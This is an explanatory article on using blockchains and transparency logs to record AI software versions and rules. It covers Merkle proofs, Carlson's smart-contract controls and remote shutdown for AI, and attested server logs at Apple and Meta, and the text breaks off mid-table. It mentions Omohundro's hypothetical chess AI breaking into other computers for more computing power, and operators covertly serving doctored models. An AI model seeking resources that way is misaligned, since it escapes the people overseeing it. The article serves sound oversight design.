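# Recording AI software on append-only ledgers, and the cost to patching it

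## What an append-only ledger records, and what AI software consists of

An append-only ledger is a record that accepts new entries and lets anyone who checks it detect whether an old entry has been changed or removed. Digital ledgers of this kind are either blockchains or transparency logs. Many computers maintain a blockchain together and agree on each addition under a shared rule. A single operator runs a transparency log, but outsiders can prove what it contains and that nobody has rewritten it. People have proposed using both for artificial intelligence. Some would put an AI system's code, or the rules it must follow, on a blockchain. Others would record only which version of the software is running, so that a user or regulator can check.

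All of these proposals respond to the worry that a company running an AI model on its own servers can swap the model, edit its instructions or switch off a safety filter without anyone outside noticing. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) remark in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the overlap between the two fields, that organisations quite often claim to run one program while others suspect them of running another. A record that the company cannot secretly rewrite would help. But software has flaws that somebody has to fix, so a record designed never to change has to accommodate changes to the software.

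### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short value computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three things nobody can feasibly do with a good hash function: work back from a hash to an input that produces it, find a second file with the same hash as a given file, or find any two files that share a hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes. Finding one for SHA-256 would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, or about 36 trillion years for the whole Bitcoin network at its 2015 speed.

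Anyone who knows a program's correct hash can check a copy from any source, even an untrusted one. Knowing which hash is correct is harder, and digital signatures partly solve that problem. A software vendor holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The vendor uses the private key to compute a signature over a file or its hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that content.

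A signature doesn't prove that everyone received the same program. A vendor, or a thief with the vendor's key, can sign a clean version for the public and a doctored one for a single target. Both signatures are valid, so the target can't tell that everyone else received something different. If every signed version has to appear in a ledger that everyone can read, the doctored version either appears there or fails the check.

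### From a chain to a tree

The simplest append-only ledger is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 5 in a chain of 100, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 6. Correcting entry 6 changes its hash too, which creates a mismatch in entry 7, and so on to the end of the chain. Anyone who kept the original hash of entry 100 will see that it has changed. Blockchains group entries into blocks and link the blocks in the same way, with each block's header containing the hash of the previous header.

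Checking a chain is slow. To verify that entry 5 belongs to a chain whose last hash you trust, you need every link from there to the end. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this. For a log of eight entries, the tree starts with the hash of each entry, h1 to h8. Hashing these in neighbouring pairs gives h12, h34, h56 and h78, and hashing those in pairs gives h1234 and h5678. The hash of the last two is the root, a single 32-byte value that depends on every entry.

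Suppose an auditor has the root and entry 3, and wants to check that entry 3 is in the log. The operator supplies h4, h12 and h5678, which form an inclusion proof. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the tree, because faking the match would require finding two inputs with the same hash. The proof takes three hashes because the log has 8 entries, or 2<sup>3</sup>, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 entries, or 2<sup>20</sup>, needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, regardless of the size of the entries.

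Real logs rarely hold a neat power of two. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for the logs of website certificates discussed below, define the root for any list of n entries. A single entry *d* has the hash H(0x00 ‖ *d*), where ‖ means joining end to end. For a longer list, let *k* be the largest power of two smaller than *n*. Then

$$\mathrm{root}(D_n) = H(\mathtt{0x01} \,\|\, \mathrm{root}(\text{first } k \text{ entries}) \,\|\, \mathrm{root}(\text{remaining } n-k \text{ entries}))$$

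The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from internal nodes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The tree can be unbalanced without harm. With seven entries, for example, the proof for the last one needs only two hashes.

A consistency proof shows that the log still contains all its earlier entries in the same order, with new entries added only at the end. An inclusion proof cannot show this. Suppose an auditor saved the root, which was the hash of h1234 and h56, when the log had six entries. Two entries later, the operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor hashes h1234 with h56 and checks the result against the saved root. The auditor then hashes h56 with h78, hashes h1234 with the result, and checks that against the new root. If both match, the six old entries are unchanged. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof never exceeds 21 hashes.

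All of this depends on the auditor having kept the old root. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to the log software Trillian, explains that if nobody has saved earlier roots, an operator can alter a record, recompute the whole tree and leave no trace. Operators therefore sign each root, producing a signed tree head, and careful users store copies. Even then, Laurie and colleagues warn, an operator can show different people different trees, each internally consistent.

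### Who may write, who may read, and what stops a rewrite

The cryptography is much the same in every ledger of this kind. They differ in who controls the record.

| Kind of ledger | Who may write | Who may read | What stops a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public blockchain | Anyone, under the network's rules | Anyone | An attacker would have to outdo the rest of the network in computing power or in money staked |
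| Permissioned blockchain | Members that some authority has approved | Members, or everyone if the members choose | The other members hold copies, know who cheated and can expel the cheat |
| Transparency log | Anyone whose submission meets the operator's admission rule | Usually anyone | Nothing prevents it, but proofs checked against saved tree heads expose it |

In a public blockchain that uses proof of work, such as Bitcoin, computers compete to solve a puzzle for the right to add the next block, and the network treats the longest valid chain as the true one. To alter an old block, an attacker must redo the work for that block and every later one, and then overtake the rest of the network. Proof of stake instead allocates the right to add blocks according to how much currency each participant has locked up. In the simplest version that Yaga and colleagues describe, a participant holding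 42 per cent of the locked-up currency adds 42 per cent of the blocks. A permissioned blockchain can do without either method because its members know one another. If a single company decides who may add blocks, however, everyone else has to trust that company, and it is unclear what the blockchain adds to an ordinary transparency log.

A transparency log makes rewriting visible, and a blockchain also makes it hard. This extra resistance requires many computers to keep their own copies of the ledger. Some blockchains also hold smart contracts, which are programs that the same computers execute. Allen and colleagues point out that every validating computer must repeat every computation, which is why these networks charge fees for it. Such repetition is tolerable for a short program that moves money, but it rules out running a large AI model in the same way.

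Ben Laurie, one of the inventors of Certificate Transparency, objected in his 2014 article *Certificate Transparency* that blockchains waste energy in perpetuity and bring in new parties to trust, namely whoever establishes the consensus. In his view, a transparency log needs no trust, since anyone can check it and prove misconduct. But under the later specification, which Laurie co-wrote, users should treat each log as a trusted third party until a separate mechanism lets them compare what they have seen, because an operator can show different users inconsistent trees.

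### Certificate Transparency, the model for software logs

Certificate Transparency is the oldest large system of this kind, and the logs that now record software descend from it. A website certificate is a statement, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that a particular key belongs to a particular domain. Browsers trusted several hundred such authorities, and any of them could vouch for any domain. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and someone used a fraudulent certificate to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Later analysis found at least 531 fraudulent certificates. According to Laurie, DigiNotar had known of the breach for more than a month, and nobody may ever learn the true total because the company lacked a complete record of what its systems had issued.

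By November of that year Laurie and a colleague had a remedy. ImperialViolet's blog post *Certificate Transparency* (2011) describes a system in which every certificate goes in a public log, browsers check for proof of logging, and domain owners watch for certificates they never ordered. Google opened the first log in March 2013, according to *Our Story*, the Certificate Transparency project's own history. Chrome began to require logging for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple followed that October. By 2025 there were more than a dozen log services, according to Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025). In 2017 the logs helped show that Symantec, then a large authority, had wrongly issued thousands of certificates, and every major platform eventually stopped trusting it.

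The time a log takes to add an entry matters for software that needs urgent repair. The inventors first wanted each certificate to carry a full inclusion proof, but this meant waiting for the log to synchronise all its copies, which could take hours or days. The certificate authorities refused. The log therefore immediately returned a signed timestamp that committed it to adding the entry within a set period, usually 24 hours. Newer logs add the entry before they respond, which causes a slight delay.

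The log records fraudulent certificates in the same way as genuine ones, without checking which they are. The certificate authority is still responsible for cancelling bad certificates, which it does outside the log. Laurie expected the same division of labour for software. The 2014 article proposed "Binary Transparency", a log of downloadable programs. It would not keep malicious programs out, but it would make it much harder to give one victim a doctored copy without anyone noticing. The programming language Go now has such a log for its packages, and Trillian's *Transparent Logging* describes how to build one for any kind of data.

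An append-only log can still be shut down. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also runs logs, would shut down its older ones on 28 February 2026. They had grown to between 7 and 10 terabytes for each six-month section and cost close to a million dollars a year. The replacement design is far cheaper, but its sections are also retired. McPherrin (2026), in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*, gave notice that those covering 2025 would stop accepting entries and committed to keeping them online only until at least the end of February. This is sensible for certificates, which are of little use once they expire, but software has no expiry date. An auditor may want to know in 2030 what an AI system was running in 2026, and somebody will have to pay to store the records until then.

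### The parts of a deployed AI system

An AI system consists of several files, or artifacts, and each can change without the others. The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and they largely determine its behaviour. A program image loads the weights and answers requests. A system prompt, usually a few pages of text, gives the model standing instructions. Configuration files control settings such as which tools the model may use. Many systems add adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task, and guardrails, which filter inputs and outputs. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026), a proposal for recording how members of the public influence AI systems, also counts datasets, policies and evaluation suites among the parts that change. These may never run when a user asks a question, but they shape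 the next version.

How often each part changes depends on the operator, but parts that take less work to change generally change more often. Anyone with access can edit a system prompt, a configuration file or a filter rule in minutes, so weekly changes are normal, and operators may make several in a day during an emergency. Changing the program image requires a rebuild and some testing, and security fixes alone will make this necessary every few weeks. A new adapter requires a modest training run. The main weights change rarely, perhaps every few months, because a new set requires a long and expensive training run.

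The components of AI software differ widely in size. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, while its system prompt may fit in ten kilobytes. Both have a 32-byte hash. A ledger can be used to detect changes only in the artifacts it covers. If it holds only the hash of the weights, an operator can rewrite the entire system prompt, change how the system treats its users, and still match the record.

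### The artifact, its hash, or a record of its use

The strongest record a ledger could hold is the artifact itself, which an auditor could then inspect for as long as the ledger lasted. This is feasible for a short smart contract or a list of rules, but not for weights. If a thousand computers each kept a copy of that 140-gigabyte model, one version would need 140 terabytes. A public blockchain would also show the artifact to everyone, including competitors and people looking for flaws to exploit. Allen and colleagues observe that existing blockchain platforms for AI appear to keep much of their training data and many of their saved models off the blockchain, often where users cannot access them.

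Most designs record a hash instead. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for logs of a training run. The logs stay in ordinary storage, where they grow with every event, and only the root of their Merkle tree goes on the blockchain, where it always takes up the same space. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a similar choice for chips that would save snapshots of a model during training. The chips could keep a short hash on the spot, or the full weights could be stored elsewhere. A hash takes up far less space, but it can only confirm a file that somebody produces, and nobody can recover the file from it. If the operator deletes the old weights or declines to hand them over, the auditor has a 32-byte hash and no file to check against it.

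A ledger can also record what the software did. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that intercepts each request a language model makes to an outside tool, such as a query to a medical database. The system writes a description of which tool the model requested, with what permissions and when. It checks this description against a policy, then hashes and signs it and adds it to a Merkle log. In tests with up to 50,000 descriptions, checking one took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices. *Right to History* (2026) proposes recording everything an AI agent does on a computer in the same way, and cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

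Records of use grow with every request, while a record of versions grows only with each release. Records of use also do not always fit the append-only pattern. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable records of conversations with language models, deliberately departs from this pattern because legitimate use of a chat can modify stored content as well as add to it. Its verifier needs information about which changes the conversation's rules allow, which a consistency proof cannot provide.

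### A permanent record of software that changes

The trade-off is between giving auditors the unalterable record they want and letting engineers change the software at short notice.

These two wishes are compatible more often than they seem, because a record can be permanent while the software it describes changes. Suppose version 1 of a system has a dangerous flaw. The operator fixes it, adds the hash of version 2 to the ledger and puts the new version into service. The entry for version 1 stays on the ledger, as it should, because anyone investigating harm done in March needs to know which version was running then. Yaga and colleagues describe blockchain applications that work the same way, treating later entries as updates to earlier ones and so keeping both a current state and a full history.

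An append-only ledger can make software harder to patch when it does more than keep a record. If the software runs from the ledger itself, as a smart contract does, a permanent entry is a permanent program unless its designers provided a way to replace it. If users' devices accept any version that appears in the ledger, adding an entry for version 2 does not stop them from accepting version 1, because its hash is still there and its inclusion proof is still valid. Whoever controls the server can therefore go back to running version 1, which security engineers call a rollback. Patchability, meaning how quickly and completely people can correct a flaw in deployed software, therefore includes taking the flawed version out of use as well as deploying the fixed one.

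## The case for putting AI code and rules on a blockchain

A ledger that only records software exposes a breach after it has happened. Some people would rather prevent the breach by writing the rules for an AI system as smart contracts. The AI must meet a contract's conditions to get whatever the contract controls, such as a payment, computing time or another piece of software.

In *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro called smart contracts "a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints" on AI systems. Self-driving cars would have to obey the rules of the road, and automated markets would have to collect the right taxes. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, had not yet opened to the public. The short article does not explain how a contract would make a car stop at a red light, and Omohundro wrote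 that many new ideas were still needed.

In O'Reilly's *Our future sits at the intersection of artificial intelligence and blockchain*, a 2015 podcast interview, Omohundro explained why AI might need such restraints. A program whose only goal is to play chess would play better with more computing power, so unless it has some reason not to, it will try to break into other computers and run itself there. Others stop dealing with people who behave like that, and Omohundro wanted a similar pressure on machines. A smart contract could plausibly apply that pressure because it can exclude anyone who fails its conditions. In March of that year, Omohundro (2015) also called for extending human law to smart contracts and autonomous entities.

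### Eleven axioms from lists of disasters

Kristen Carlson, a researcher in a neurosurgery department at Harvard Medical School, turned the idea into a full scheme in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019). "Distributed ledger technology" is another name for blockchains, and the paper uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that exceeds human abilities in general.

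Carlson started from published lists of ways AI could become dangerous, including those by Roman Yampolskiy, Alexey Turchin and Nick Bostrom, and looked for measures that would remove each danger or make it less likely. Many dangers called for measures already on the list, which grew to eleven. Carlson calls these axioms, meaning methods whose details engineers can fill in later. As a check, Carlson then considered what would go wrong without each one.

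| Axiom | What the ledger holds or does | What Carlson expects without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licences bought on a market | Controls access to critical technology | Corrupt state licensing, or dangerous technology free to all |
| 2. Ethics, the values behind a system's choices | Stores the values | Users cannot tell whether an AI has safeguards |
| 3. Morality, meaning no force or fraud | Stores the definition | Immoral people or machines obtain dangerous technology |
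| 4. A control system with values at its root | Supplies those values | Uncontrolled behaviour |
| 5. Unique codes for hardware and software | Identifies each component | Nobody can specify what to restrict or what failed |
| 6. Configuration items | Runs them as smart contracts | Nobody can shut down individual modules |
| 7. Verified identity | Replaces the issuer of identity documents | Impersonation of people or of trusted AI |
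| 8. Smart contracts | Executes them | Enforcement too slow for AI |
| 9. Decentralised applications | Holds encrypted code modules | Key modules are easier to hack |
| 10. Audit trail | Logs each use | Misuse goes unnoticed |
| 11. Social ostracism | Runs petitions to deny resources | A misbehaving AI keeps its access to resources |

Carlson counts eight of these as ledger-based, all except the first, third and sixth, but the paper's descriptions of those three also involve the ledger.

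Carlson often matches dangers to axioms quickly. He prescribes verified identity against a saboteur who impersonates an employee, and axioms 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10 against a virus that gets into a nuclear arsenal. His answer to Bostrom's AI that turns the world into paperclips is ostracism and the definition of morality. Carlson judged that these measures ought to help but tested none of them. He writes that "ensuring" safety means reducing the probability of a danger, and that a formal proof may be impossible. He also concedes that the axioms offer no guaranteed answer to machines taking everyone's jobs, and that by themselves they do not seem to stop a single AI from reaching overwhelming power.

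Carlson wants the stored ethics to be visible to everyone and impossible to alter or delete, so that a whole class of AI systems can share the same values. The definition of morality is deliberately minimal, counting as moral any voluntary exchange and any choice that affects nobody else. Carlson argues that this standard is easier to check than whether an action produces the best balance of pleasure over suffering, but admits that it does not deal with an AI persuasive enough to talk people into anything.

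Rules on a ledger don't restrain an AI unless something makes it obey them, which is the purpose of the fourth axiom. Carlson would ideally have every action follow logically from values at the top of the control system, but would accept any hierarchy transparent enough to show how the values are applied. Today's language models have no such hierarchy. Their behaviour comes from billions of weights, so an operator can train a model on a ledger's list of ethics or paste the list into the system prompt, but cannot guarantee that the model will comply.

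### One component, from identifier to shutdown

Carlson describes the parts of the scheme separately, but they are easier to judge together. Carlson's example of something too dangerous to leave freely available is an algorithm that lets an AI rewrite its own program.

In Carlson's scheme, the algorithm first gets a unique identifier, like a car's vehicle identification number. It also gets a configuration item, a term from disaster-recovery planning for a small on-board program that lets the parts of a system recognise one another, set themselves up and report faults. Here the configuration item is a smart contract, which can carry the supplier's safety declaration and the ethics that the component must follow.

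A developer who wants to use the algorithm needs a licence. The ledger is permissioned, so the developer has to prove their identity. The licence contract might then require the consent of two-thirds, or all, of the signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles, a statement on responsible AI development that 1,273 AI workers had signed when Carlson wrote. It could also require a safety declaration. The licence would not let the developer change the algorithm's code.

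When the developer's system tries to load the algorithm, the two exchange what Carlson calls a handshake, which is itself a smart contract. The algorithm is blocked by default and can run only after every party to the contract withdraws its block. Carlson borrows this design from cell division, where checkpoints block each stage until the cell passes a test.

From then on the ledger logs each use. If any party detects a breach of any clause, the configuration item can shut the algorithm down remotely, without a person's decision. Identity certificates also expire, so a developer who stops renewing them loses access. A broader breach, of the Asilomar Principles, could trigger a petition that cuts the AI off from other technology too.

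This scheme is coherent as a set of controls over willing participants, but it depends on the algorithm being unable to run without its configuration item. A thief who copies the code and removes that item has no contract to satisfy. Carlson partly concedes this, noting that there may be no solution for military robots and criminal AI once the means are already available. The shutdown rule also creates a risk, since one mistaken or hostile party could switch off a system that a hospital relies on. Breaches also have to be reported to the contract somehow. Omohundro expected that AI systems would have to translate sensor readings into terms precise enough for a contract, in which case the contract restraining one AI would depend on information from another.

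### Contracts for an AI too fast to follow

Carlson's main reason for automation is speed. Once an AI can improve itself, Carlson expects new generations to succeed one another in fractions of a second, and a malevolent one could appear before anybody noticed. People cannot review software that fast, so each generation would have to review the next. A new generation would need certain algorithms, hardware and control systems that only its predecessor could license, and the contract would release them only if the new generation satisfied its predecessor's values.

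A single predecessor might have gone wrong, so the journal version of Carlson's paper requires many AIs to agree before the ledger unlocks the next generation. Carlson thinks a faulty AI is far less likely to get through with 500 of them competing. This assumes that the 500 fail independently. If they share training data or a common ancestor, they may also share flaws, which would make their combined vote little more reliable than a single AI's.

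Actual blockchains are also slow by this standard. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, according to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date*, so a contract there cannot interrupt something that takes a fraction of a second. Carlson's scheme could still work, because a new generation waits by default until it has permission. But the ledger would then limit the pace of development, and a developer who ignored it would be faster. Carlson, by contrast, expects those without smart contracts to lose out because their enforcement is slow and costly.

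Kolber (2018), in *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*, a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, argues that people really fear machines controlling important matters, not machines being intelligent, and that blockchains give machines more control. If so, handing oversight to contracts that run without people adds to the danger Carlson wants to reduce. Carlson would presumably reply that people will lose control of fast-moving AI anyway, and that rules they wrote beforehand are better than none. The strength of that reply depends on how well they wrote the rules and on whether anyone can amend them, which Carlson would allow by consensus of the signatories.

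### What the reviewers asked for

The journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* received Carlson's paper on 1 June 2019 and accepted it on 3 July. Both anonymous peer reviews were favourable. One reviewer asked for clearer objectives, an explanation of how the work differed from earlier publications, and a fuller account of results and future work. This reviewer also found the organisation confusing, disliked the first person singular and suggested moving two large tables to the back. The other asked for an outline in the introduction, a few opening lines in the methods section and a correction to a heading.

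Carlson made most of the changes the reviewers requested. The published paper has the outline, the opening lines and the tables in appendices, though it keeps the phrase "I define ethics". Neither reviewer asked whether a blockchain could store an AI's code, how a contract would detect a breach or why an AI would obey, so publication is weak evidence that the scheme would work.

The journal version also has a twelfth axiom, game theory and mechanism design, the study of rules under which participants gain by cooperating and telling the truth. In the preprint, Carlson had called this perhaps the most significant omission. In the published paper, he suggests that well-designed incentives, together with component codes, verified identity and a transparent ledger, might be enough to generate the other axioms. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that every axiom is necessary.

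### FICO's ledger for building models

FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses a ledger for a more modest purpose. Its *How to Use Blockchain to Build Responsible AI* describes a method that the company applied to patent in 2018 and received a patent for in 2023. The method's inventor had seen data scientists at banks build a model alone and then leave. The bank would delete their directories, and nobody could then say how the model worked or what data had gone into it.

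In FICO's method, a team first agrees on the model's purpose, the algorithms and data it may use, the tests it must pass and who will do each task, and records these requirements on the ledger. As the work proceeds, the ledger records each variable in the model, who wrote or changed its code, which tests they ran and which manager approved the result. FICO says it releases no model until every step is complete. If a variable later proves faulty, staff can search the ledger for every model in production that uses it, which makes repair easier.

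FICO's ledger, like Carlson's, can block actions as well as record them, but it blocks releases inside one company, where managers can enforce the rule. The evidence for it comes from FICO itself, which mentions two industry awards but gives no figures for errors caught or time saved. FICO had run the same process with an ordinary tracking document since 2010. It calls the new version a "shared ledger" but doesn't say whether anyone outside the company keeps a copy, and without outside copies FICO could rewrite the record.

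### How much of an AI system fits

FICO stores facts about models, while Carlson's ninth axiom would put the code modules themselves on the ledger. Whether that is practical depends on the modules' size. Ethereum measures work in units called gas and currently allows 60 million in each block. Contracts store data in 32-byte words. Filling an empty word costs 20,000 gas, which *EIP-5022* (Green, 2022) proposed to double. *EIP-8038* (Silva, Ng and Dietrichs, 2025) lists a further 2,100 gas for the first access to a word, for a total of 22,100.

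A fairly small language model has 7 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights fill 14 gigabytes:

$$\frac{14 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{32\ \text{bytes per word}} = 437.5\ \text{million words}$$

$$\frac{437.5 \times 10^{6} \times 22{,}100\ \text{gas}}{60 \times 10^{6}\ \text{gas per block}} \approx 161{,}000\ \text{blocks}$$

With a block every 12 seconds, that is 22 days of Ethereum's entire capacity, during which nobody else could make a payment. The sum leaves out the cost of sending the data to the network, which would add a little. By the same method, other parts of an AI system come out as follows, with typical sizes assumed for each:

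| Artifact | Size | Share of Ethereum's present capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One hash | 32 bytes | 0.04 per cent of a block |
| System prompt or list of rules | 10 kilobytes | 12 per cent of a block |
| Source code of a small program | 1 megabyte | 12 blocks, or just over 2 minutes |
| Adapter | 50 megabytes | 576 blocks, or about 2 hours |
| Weights, 7 billion parameters | 14 gigabytes | 22 days |
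| Weights, 70 billion parameters | 140 gigabytes | 224 days |

An upgrade called Glamsterdam will change these figures. The Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the network's published specifications, raise the charge for storing a new word to 97,920 gas. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) is aiming for a block limit of 200 million gas after the upgrade. Even at that higher limit, storing the 14-gigabyte model would take 30 days. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that developers have kept the higher storage charge, and CryptoPotato expects the upgrade to reach the main network in late January or early February.

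The price is deliberately high to limit how fast the stored data grows. According to The Defiant, the new pricing should permit growth of 120 gibibytes a year. Under the specifications, each 32-byte word counts as 64 bytes, so this one model would use more than a fifth of that allowance.

The model could be stored more cheaply elsewhere on the blockchain. Storing it as contract code currently costs 200 gas a byte, which cuts the time needed to six and a half days, though the upgrade raises that price to 1,530 gas. Sending it as transaction data costs at most 40 gas a byte under the current rules, according to a list of price changes in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, and would take 1.3 days. But contracts cannot read old transaction data, so this would only archive the model.

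Running the model on the chain is even less practical. A typical model of this kind uses all its weights for each word, or piece of a word, that it produces. Reading them all once from storage, at 2,100 gas per read, would take about two days of the whole network's capacity, not counting the arithmetic.

A permissioned blockchain avoids most of these limits, and Carlson wants one for critical modules. Ten organisations could easily each keep a copy of a 14-gigabyte file. They would need to encrypt it, or all ten would have the model. Somebody would still have to decrypt it on an ordinary machine to run it, and the ledger would not control the decrypted copy.

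A public blockchain can hold the small parts of a codebase in full: lists of rules, system prompts that the operator is willing to publish, and the short contracts that grant or refuse access. It can also hold source code if the code is compact and the operator will pay. For weights, large program images and training data, it can hold only hashes. A busy AI service would also have to batch its usage log, because Ethereum could record only about 226 separate hashes a second even if it did nothing else.

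Even the small contracts depend on a network whose prices can change. Developers called off a test of Glamsterdam in October after a security firm warned that it could affect existing contracts. CryptoPotato cites an Ethereum Foundation developer's estimate that about 15,000 are at risk, some of which could run out of gas partway through. If one of those contracts held the licence for an AI component, Carlson's default would keep the component off until somebody repaired the contract.

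## The case for logging each version and keeping the software outside the ledger

Most deployed systems keep the software on ordinary servers and record only a hash of each version. Engineers can replace the software as often as they like, because earlier entries don't limit what the next version may contain. The log keeps a permanent list of what they released. This does less than Carlson wanted, since a list of hashes cannot make an AI follow a rule. Supporters accept this limitation so that the software can be repaired quickly.

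### What the log promises each user

Logging each version is meant to stop the operator from secretly serving one user a different version from everyone else's. The log for the programming language Go is a simple example. According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, each entry holds a package's name, version number and hash, so anyone can check that no version has two hashes. A doctored copy meant for one developer would show up in the log as a second hash for the same version, or the developer's tools would reject it.

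An AI service on a company's servers is harder to check because the user never receives the software. To verify what the server is running, the user's phone relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of the server's processor that keeps even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. The processor signs an attestation, a statement containing the hash of the software it has loaded, and the phone checks that hash against the log.

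With only a log, the operator could still single someone out. The operator could log a doctored version openly, run it on one server and send a particular journalist's requests there. Every phone would accept that server, because its software is in the log. Apple and Meta both try to prevent this by hiding the sender's identity from their own servers. Requests pass through another company's relay, which strips out the sender's internet address. Each request also carries a credential showing that the sender may use the service, without identifying them.

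If 1,000 servers share requests evenly and one runs the doctored version, that server receives about one request in a thousand, from whoever happens to send it. To have a 50% chance of catching the journalist's next request, the operator would need to run the doctored version on 500 servers, which would handle half of everyone's requests.

### Eventual transparency

In April 2025 Meta required that any attempt to weaken its system's privacy protection make the system "fail closed or become publicly discoverable". If the server's software is missing from the log, the system fails closed, meaning that the phone sends nothing. If the software is in the log but malicious, phones will accept it, and somebody has to inspect the software to discover the problem.

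The second case is called eventual transparency here. Bad code may run for a while, but it is likely to be found, and the operator cannot quietly erase the record of having released it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) similarly argues that public scrutiny can help people find and fix problems sooner, and that this is a large improvement on just trusting the company.

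Logging may reveal a bad version only after it has harmed users. Someone whose private messages leak in the first week gains little from a researcher's report in the third month. But somebody would have to recognise every bad version before it ran to stop them all in advance, and a smart contract helps with that no more than a log does. The prospect of discovery also deters a company with a reputation to lose, though it deters a thief with stolen credentials much less.

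Researchers can find problems more easily when they have a specific claim to disprove. According to transparency.dev, the Oak team at Google DeepMind therefore has developers sign time-limited endorsements, which make testable claims about a program. The signatures go in Rekor, a public transparency log.

Researchers also need the software itself, which they may receive well after its hash is logged. Suppose a chip maker privately warns an operator of a flaw that affects many companies. The operator should install the fix at once, but publishing the new image would let attackers compare it with the old one and find the flaw before other companies had patched it. If the operator logs the hash first and publishes the image later, it can install the fix without delay. Until then, outsiders know that a new version exists but cannot see what it does.

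### An update, step by step

Suppose engineers discover that a malformed request to their AI service can expose part of another user's message. They have fixed the source code and now need to replace version 41 with version 42.

1. The engineers build version 42, turning the source code into a program image. If the build is reproducible, anyone with the source can produce exactly the same file.
2. They compute the image's hash.
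3. They send the hash to the log, with a label for the part of the system it belongs to. The log's operator adds an entry with the time.
4. The log's operator returns a proof. For a log built on a Merkle tree, this is an inclusion proof with a signed tree head. For a simpler log, it is a signed statement containing the hash, the label and the time.
5. The service's operator starts new servers with version 42. Each processor hashes the image as it loads. The software generates a pair of keys inside the TEE, and the processor signs an attestation covering the image's hash and the public key. The operator directs new requests to these servers and shuts down the old ones.
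6. Before sending a request, a phone receives the attestation and the proof. It checks that the processor is genuine, that the two hashes match and that the proof is valid. It then encrypts the request with the public key from the attestation. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
7. The operator publishes the image, perhaps weeks later. Researchers hash it, compare the result with the log and look for flaws.

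The public key has to be in the attestation. Otherwise an operator could show the phone an attestation from a clean server and collect the data on another.

The phone needs only the key for checking the log's signatures, not a list of approved hashes. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, the security firm NCC Group's audit of Meta's system, give smooth upgrades as the reason for this design. If the hashes were in the app, every repair would have to wait for an app update, and people who had not installed it would lose the service. With only the log's key in the app, Meta can change the servers every day without updating the app.

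This arrangement makes repairs depend on the log. If the log is down, the operator cannot get a proof for version 42, and phones will refuse any server that runs it. Rollback to version 41 is also possible until its proof expires or the operator revokes it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers use Apple's own chips and a stripped-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so its staff cannot open a session on a server during an outage and read the data passing through it. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while they are running.

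Apple records the hashes of all this code in a transparency log. A user's device encrypts each request only for a small group of servers whose attested hashes match a logged release. Apple protects the model files on the server against alteration in the same way as the code, but its public commitments about the log mention only code. It promises to publish every production image within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. The second condition presumably exists because the servers share code with iPhones and Macs, which may need the same fix.

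Outsiders have fairly good tools for checking these claims. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (October 2024) describes a kit that runs on a Mac with 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use it to check the log's consistency, download the programs in each release, start a release in a virtual machine and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple also released the source code of some components, including the one that enforces the log check on users' devices. It offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can run unattested code on a server, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that gives full control over what the server runs. Apple also had Ernst & Young examine management's account of its controls over server setup for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026).

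On 8 June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple built its new models with the technology behind Google's Gemini models and that the most demanding tasks would run on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). The servers with Apple chips remain in use.

| | On Apple's hardware | On Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors | Apple's | Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs |
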